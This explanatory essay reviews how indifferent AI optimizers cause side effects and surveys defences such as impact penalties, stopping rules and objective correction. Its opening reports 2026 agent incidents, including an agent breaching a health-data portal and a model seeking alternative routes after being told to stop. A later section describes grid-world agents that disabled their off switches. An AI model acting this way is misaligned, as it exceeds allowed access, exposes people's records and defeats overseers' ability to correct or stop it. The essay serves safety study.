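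OpenAI has also had incidents. The president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discussed one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before a Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The magazine Information Age reported that nobody told the government until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

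If the agent entered the portal to get data for its task, the intrusion was a means to that task, and if the agent worked around a login check, the intrusion was also adversarial. Any harm to patients from the exposure of their records would still be a side effect, because that harm would not have helped the agent get the data. A deliberate breach can therefore harm people as a side effect.

### When the bound is a lack of ability

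None of these incidents came near a catastrophe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

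If side effects are bounded only by a system's limited ability, that gives no support to the hope that harms from indifferent systems will stay bounded, since ability is increasing. For example, a program may be unable to design an industrial plant big enough to heat a river, but that doesn't show the river will stay safe as the program improves.

The limit is also becoming harder to locate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published the same month, agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's report lists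 as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

METR's agreement concerns catastrophe, so it supports "bounded" only in the sense that disasters stay very unlikely, and only for models of that summer. Ordinary damage could still grow steadily, even if the rate of misbehaviour falls. If the rate drops from 80% to 30%, the average damage per task still rises when each harmful action does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as before.

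### What else changed

The raw number of incidents in 2026 is nearly useless as evidence about capability, because several other things were changing at the same time.

More agents were at work. If the share of tasks that end in damage halves while companies run ten times as many tasks, the number of damaging tasks rises fivefold. The number of tasks to divide by is hard to determine even for a single company. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, but most of those runs may never have offered a real target.

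Agents also had more access. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as planned, and it ran the models without the safeguards that come with its products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access. A weaker model with the same access might have done less, or nothing worth reporting, but the incident record doesn't show which.

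Some of the apparent rise in incidents comes from more thorough searching. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, which dated from January, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few organizations could do this for older models. It also matters whether the errors of larger models become more random or more purposeful, because random errors are more likely to stay near the ordinary level of accidents.

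The largest obstacle to applying this evidence to indifferent optimizers is that language models know a great deal about people, which can make their side effects worse or better. Mythos 5 needed that knowledge to get through registration forms, which a system that understood only the physical world could not have done. But knowing what people want is presumably also why many newer models leave more of their users' files alone. An indifferent optimizer would have no reason to stop uploading its package on learning that a server was live on the public internet. When Anthropic replayed the incident and told Mythos 5 this unambiguously, the model stopped uploading by that route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

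The agents that Pan and colleagues trained had the least information about people. The traffic controller received only the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It still stranded its passengers once its network was large enough, but it could do nothing worse because it controlled only an accelerator and a brake.

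## Ways to limit harm without modelling people

Developers can protect people by giving a system as little reach as the traffic controller had, but a system that can affect very little is of little use. Other proposals restrict how hard the system searches or how much it changes the world, or let people correct its objective as it works. None of these approaches requires the system to predict what people want or do, though most need somebody to supply information about people.

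### Stopping the search early

Quantilizers limit a search by picking at random from the top fraction of the options. Marklund and colleagues study a different limit. Their agent starts from the best uninformed policies, like that of the untrained robot lying on the floor. It then shifts towards policies that score well, but pays a penalty for moving away from where it started. It maximizes

λ × (average score) − (KL divergence from the starting policies).

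The number λ is the optimization pressure. At zero, the agent doesn't optimize, and the world stays roughly as it is.

According to a theorem called Goldilocks' Law, however few bits of information a designer can convey about people's preferences, there is some objective within that limit and some amount of optimization pressure that together give people a better average result than no optimization. The main condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

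The theorem shows only that some limited optimization pressure is better than none. The claim that too much is catastrophic comes from a separate bound on how much an objective must contain to be safe, which needs stronger assumptions. Goldilocks' Law also doesn't give a developer a way to find the right objective or the right pressure. For example, a company running Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system would have seen revenue and engagement keep rising after the total benefit to people had started to fall.

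*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction, because a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how misleading the proxy is. At zero degrees, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

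In two dimensions, the shape is like a fenced field. Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points 30 degrees north of east. Someone who walks east from the middle of the field gains on both measures. At the fence, the walker may still be able to get further east by following it. But if that means turning more than 60 degrees towards the south, every step along the fence lowers the true reward.

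A walker who knows only that the true direction lies within 30 degrees of east can still work out when to stop, using eastward progress as a proxy. Once the walker has turned 60 degrees from east, each step gains half as much ground eastward as it did at first, and turning further could lose ground in the true direction. So the walker should stop when the eastward gain per step falls below half its initial rate. If the true direction lies within θ of east, the threshold is sin θ times the initial rate.

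Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. It gives up this much because it stops as soon as any possible reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most would still be rising.

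The rule needs one piece of information about people, a limit on how far the proxy may diverge from what they want, measured as an angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could help estimate this limit. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Engineers who don't know how their cost formula relates to life on the river can't justify an estimate much below 90 degrees, and at 90 degrees the rule stops at the first turn. The angle also depends on what the system can do, so an estimate made when a program could choose only pumps may be wrong once it can order a dam.

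### Penalizing change

A developer could instead limit how much the system changes the world, without limiting how hard it searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in the ideal case where the system keeps every attribute its objective omits exactly as it was, any rise in its score is a real gain for people, provided its objective values the remaining attributes as people do.

Holding features constant can be very restrictive. In the recommendation system example, keeping diversity and well-being at their starting level of 7 leaves no room to improve anything, so the total stays at 16. The designers would also have to know which features to hold constant, and an objective usually omits something because nobody thought of it.

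Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to avoid this by penalizing large changes of any kind. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R measures its impact and μ sets the strength of the penalty. They limit how high u can go, so that success at the task can't justify an unlimited impact.

R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of facts from a list of millions or billions. The facts are varied, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. To make the world in which the AI stays off a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Nobody has to list what people value, because an AI that took over the world would disturb too many of the facts along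 the way. But Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI that had already gained control could set all of the facts to any values.

The strength of the penalty, μ, is hard to choose. A developer could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in small steps. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and become dangerous on the next one. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy and the development of AI.

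One proposal is to exempt the output people want, such as a message, from the impact penalty. This prevents the AI from affecting the world by other routes but leaves the message itself unrestricted. A power plant design is such a message. Even if the program affected the world only through its design, the river would still warm up once the company built the plant.

### The choice of baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties for agents that learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β × d(s, s′). Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their own measure of the difference, called relative reachability, is

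d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(E(s′, x) − E(s, x), 0),

summed over all N possible states x. E(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with goals:

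d(s, s′) = (1/M) × Σ |V(s′, g) − V(s, g)|,

summed over M auxiliary goals g. V(s, g) is the best score that the agent could achieve from state s if g were its goal. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports, agents in simple grid worlds behaved conservatively even when the researchers generated these goals at random. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to leave people out, because random goals contain no information about what people want. It works because a smashed object or a blocked path makes many different goals harder to reach.

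Both measures depend on the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show the problems a poor baseline causes. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. In another, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

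| Baseline | World used for comparison | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent started | Agent takes the sushi off the belt | Agent saves the vase |
| Inaction | As it would be if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves the sushi alone | In most versions, agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase |

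A penalty measured against the starting state penalizes the agent for any irreversible change, including a customer eating lunch. A penalty measured against inaction penalizes it for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems but needs a forecast of delayed effects. Without one, an agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt and receive no penalty when it broke a few steps later.

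Even the stepwise baseline depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Since the crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

Designers also choose whether to penalize gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. In an off-switch test using the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. But penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to improve anything.

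### Harms that an impact penalty misses

The relative reachability formula counts all states equally, although people care far more about some than others. Suppose the world consists of 20 yes-or-no facts that the agent can normally set either way. If the agent makes one of them permanent, half of the roughly one million possible states become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5, whether it has smashed a vase or killed the last fish in the river. Making a second fact permanent adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001, so the more damage an agent has done, the less it is penalized for doing more.

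Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, with the weights learned from human feedback, which would put information about people back into the system. Their experiments already used some of this information, because they chose β separately for each grid world to get the best results according to the designers' real preferences, which the agents never saw.

Both formulas also measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can do. Suppose a program drains a town's reservoir but could refill it within a day. It has lost almost no options, so its penalty is small, even if it leaves the reservoir empty all summer. A more capable system can reverse more of its own changes, so it may receive a smaller penalty for the same harm to people.

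Scale is also a problem, because the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which isn't practical beyond grid worlds. Researchers therefore built SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living and dead cells evolve by fixed rules and a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described side effects as a large, unsolved problem and said that both penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

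*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game played on a grid of cells, with a single auxiliary goal. The researchers trained a network on random exploration to compress each view of the game into one number, rather than choosing the goal by hand. The agents then had to preserve their ability to increase that number. They completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, but SafeLife is much simpler than a real environment such as a river with towns on it.

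Progress since then has been modest. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the field and still found low impact hard to define formally. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty, μ, while the system is in use and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on setting μ by guesswork, but it limits only how often something goes wrong, not how severe the harm is.

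### Correcting the objective as effects appear

People could also let the system act on the world, then correct its objective when they see something they dislike. In the interactive model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and each time keep the robot's objective, replace it or switch the robot off.

In the worst case, checking on the robot doesn't help at all. Between two checks, it might ruin something its objective omits for a negligible gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Checks can help if the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from omitted attributes only to use them for its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people give such a robot the attributes where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good, then close enough to the starting point, every rise in its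 score makes people better off.

Combining these updates with limits on impact works even better. People choose the two attributes where extra resources do the most and the least good, let the robot trade between them, and have it hold everything else constant. The recommendation system would first trade revenue against diversity until both reached 5, then engagement against well-being until both reached 5. After these two updates, the total is 20, the best possible. But people need to know how much they value all four attributes, including those that are hard to measure, and the robot needs to be able to hold the others constant.

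The guarantee also depends on speed. The robot must not move further between checks than the distance over which its current objective is reliable. If a program can safely shift five units of water between towns before anyone looks, people need to check every five months when it shifts one unit a month, and daily when it shifts five units a day. The time between checks shrinks in proportion as the system gets faster, but the time people need to meet and review its actions stays about the same.

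Correction can also come too late, however often people check, because the harm is slow to appear. If factories double their use of a chemical every five years and its effects take 20 years to show, they will be using 16 times as much by the time anyone notices. Some changes, such as the extinction of a fish species, can't be undone. Checks also fail if the robot interferes with them, as the agents that disabled their off switches did.

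Marklund and colleagues suggest three ways to update an agent's objective during use. People could comment on what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. All three give the agent information about people, and an agent that does the last one well has a human model. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future research to establish when continual updating is enough to avert a catastrophe.

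### A design that works as requested

The simplest arrangement might be for an AI to produce only technical designs, with people deciding which ones to build. The AI would then have no direct effect beyond what it puts on a page or screen. The researcher John Wentworth described a way this arrangement could fail in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020).

Someone asks a future language model for a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. The model would have said that the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, but it did not include this in its answer because nobody asked. With the plans public, anyone can soon build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

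The bombs are a side effect, since the model would have produced the same design if people were immune to explosions. Restricting an AI to reversible actions wouldn't help either, because nobody can take back published information. Wentworth argues that people want powerful AI precisely for problems too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask.

Several readers disagreed. One replied that nothing is guaranteed never to cause harm, and that the usual argument for AI tools is only that they wouldn't actively work against people. Wentworth answered with the example of a bomber whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake until engineers put a small rubber wheel on one lever. Designers have to solve a safety problem only once, but if they leave it to users, someone can make the mistake each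 time the product is used.

The same reader thought this was too pessimistic, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology. If the expected number of accidents starts at 0.1 a year and halves every year, the expected total over all time is only 0.2. But the argument holds only if the risk per use falls faster than use grows, and even one accident with a thermonuclear weapon could be too many.

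Other commenters thought the scenario was a misuse problem, to be solved by controlling access to the model. Wentworth agreed that this was necessary but not sufficient, since a small, well-meaning group could also forget to ask about bombs. Another commenter pointed out that besides a design, building a weapon takes materials and a great deal of electricity, which governments watch for. These requirements are a reason to think that many dangerous designs would do less harm than the scenario suggests, but they give no protection where the materials are ordinary.

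One commenter noted that a model trained to imitate human writing might be more likely to reproduce dangerous ideas. If 99% of the people who invented a dangerous generator noticed the problem and kept quiet, the published articles would come from the 1% who hadn't noticed, and the model would learn to imitate those articles.

Wentworth concludes that an AI needs a better model of what people want as the problems it solves become more complex. Some of the readers' suggestions also require the AI to model people. One is that it should make sure the user understands the consequences before it hands over a design. A partial alternative is a standard list of physical questions, such as whether a device could release its energy all at once. An AI that knows only physics could answer them, but somebody would still have to write the list.

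### What happens after a ban

When reviewers find a danger and developers ban the option that causes it, the optimizer moves to the best remaining option, which may be similar enough to do much the same harm. Yudkowsky called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If the company forbids the plant program to release hot water into the river, the next cheapest design might use a lake. If it forbids that too, the program might pump the water underground and warm the town's wells.

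*What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, an online discussion, examines a proposed goal for an AI that designs fusion plants. The goal covered radiation levels, but a critic asked about toxic chemicals, then waste heat, then magnets that might disrupt electronics, and eventually self-replicating machines. A reply suggested giving the AI smaller tasks and having people check each one. Smaller tasks leave the AI fewer options at each step, so fewer need to be banned, but people who check the parts separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them.

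Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they have found it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein add that people stop patching an idea when they can think of no more objections, which may be before it is safe.

The opposing view, that a fixed side effect stays fixed, is right when the fix protects people without changing the optimizer's options, as the town's algae filters do. A ban changes those options, so the optimizer looks for another, which may have side effects of its own.

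An optimizer that is indifferent to harm doesn't prefer harmful designs, so the number of bans needed to reach a safe one depends on how common harm is among the best remaining designs. Suppose a company always picks the cheapest design still allowed, and each ban removes one harmful design. If one in ten of the cheapest designs is harmful, at random, the company's first choice will usually be safe. If 99 in 100 are harmful, it will take 99 bans on average to reach a safe one. Harm is more likely to be that common when it saves money, as leaving out a cooling tower does.

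Limiting the damage works better than banning one way of causing it. A rule that no plant may warm any body of water by more than a tenth of a degree covers the river, the lake and the wells. The program will still go up to the limit, and may move the heat somewhere the rule doesn't cover, such as the air over the town.

Refrigerants are a real example of both patterns. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons has lasted, and manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons, which do almost no damage to the ozone layer. But the most common hydrofluorocarbon warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back on those gases too. It still causes much less warming than the chlorofluorocarbon it replaced, so the substitutions have reduced the harm overall. But the search for substitutes was never indifferent to side effects,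 because scientists and regulators were checking each new gas for other problems.
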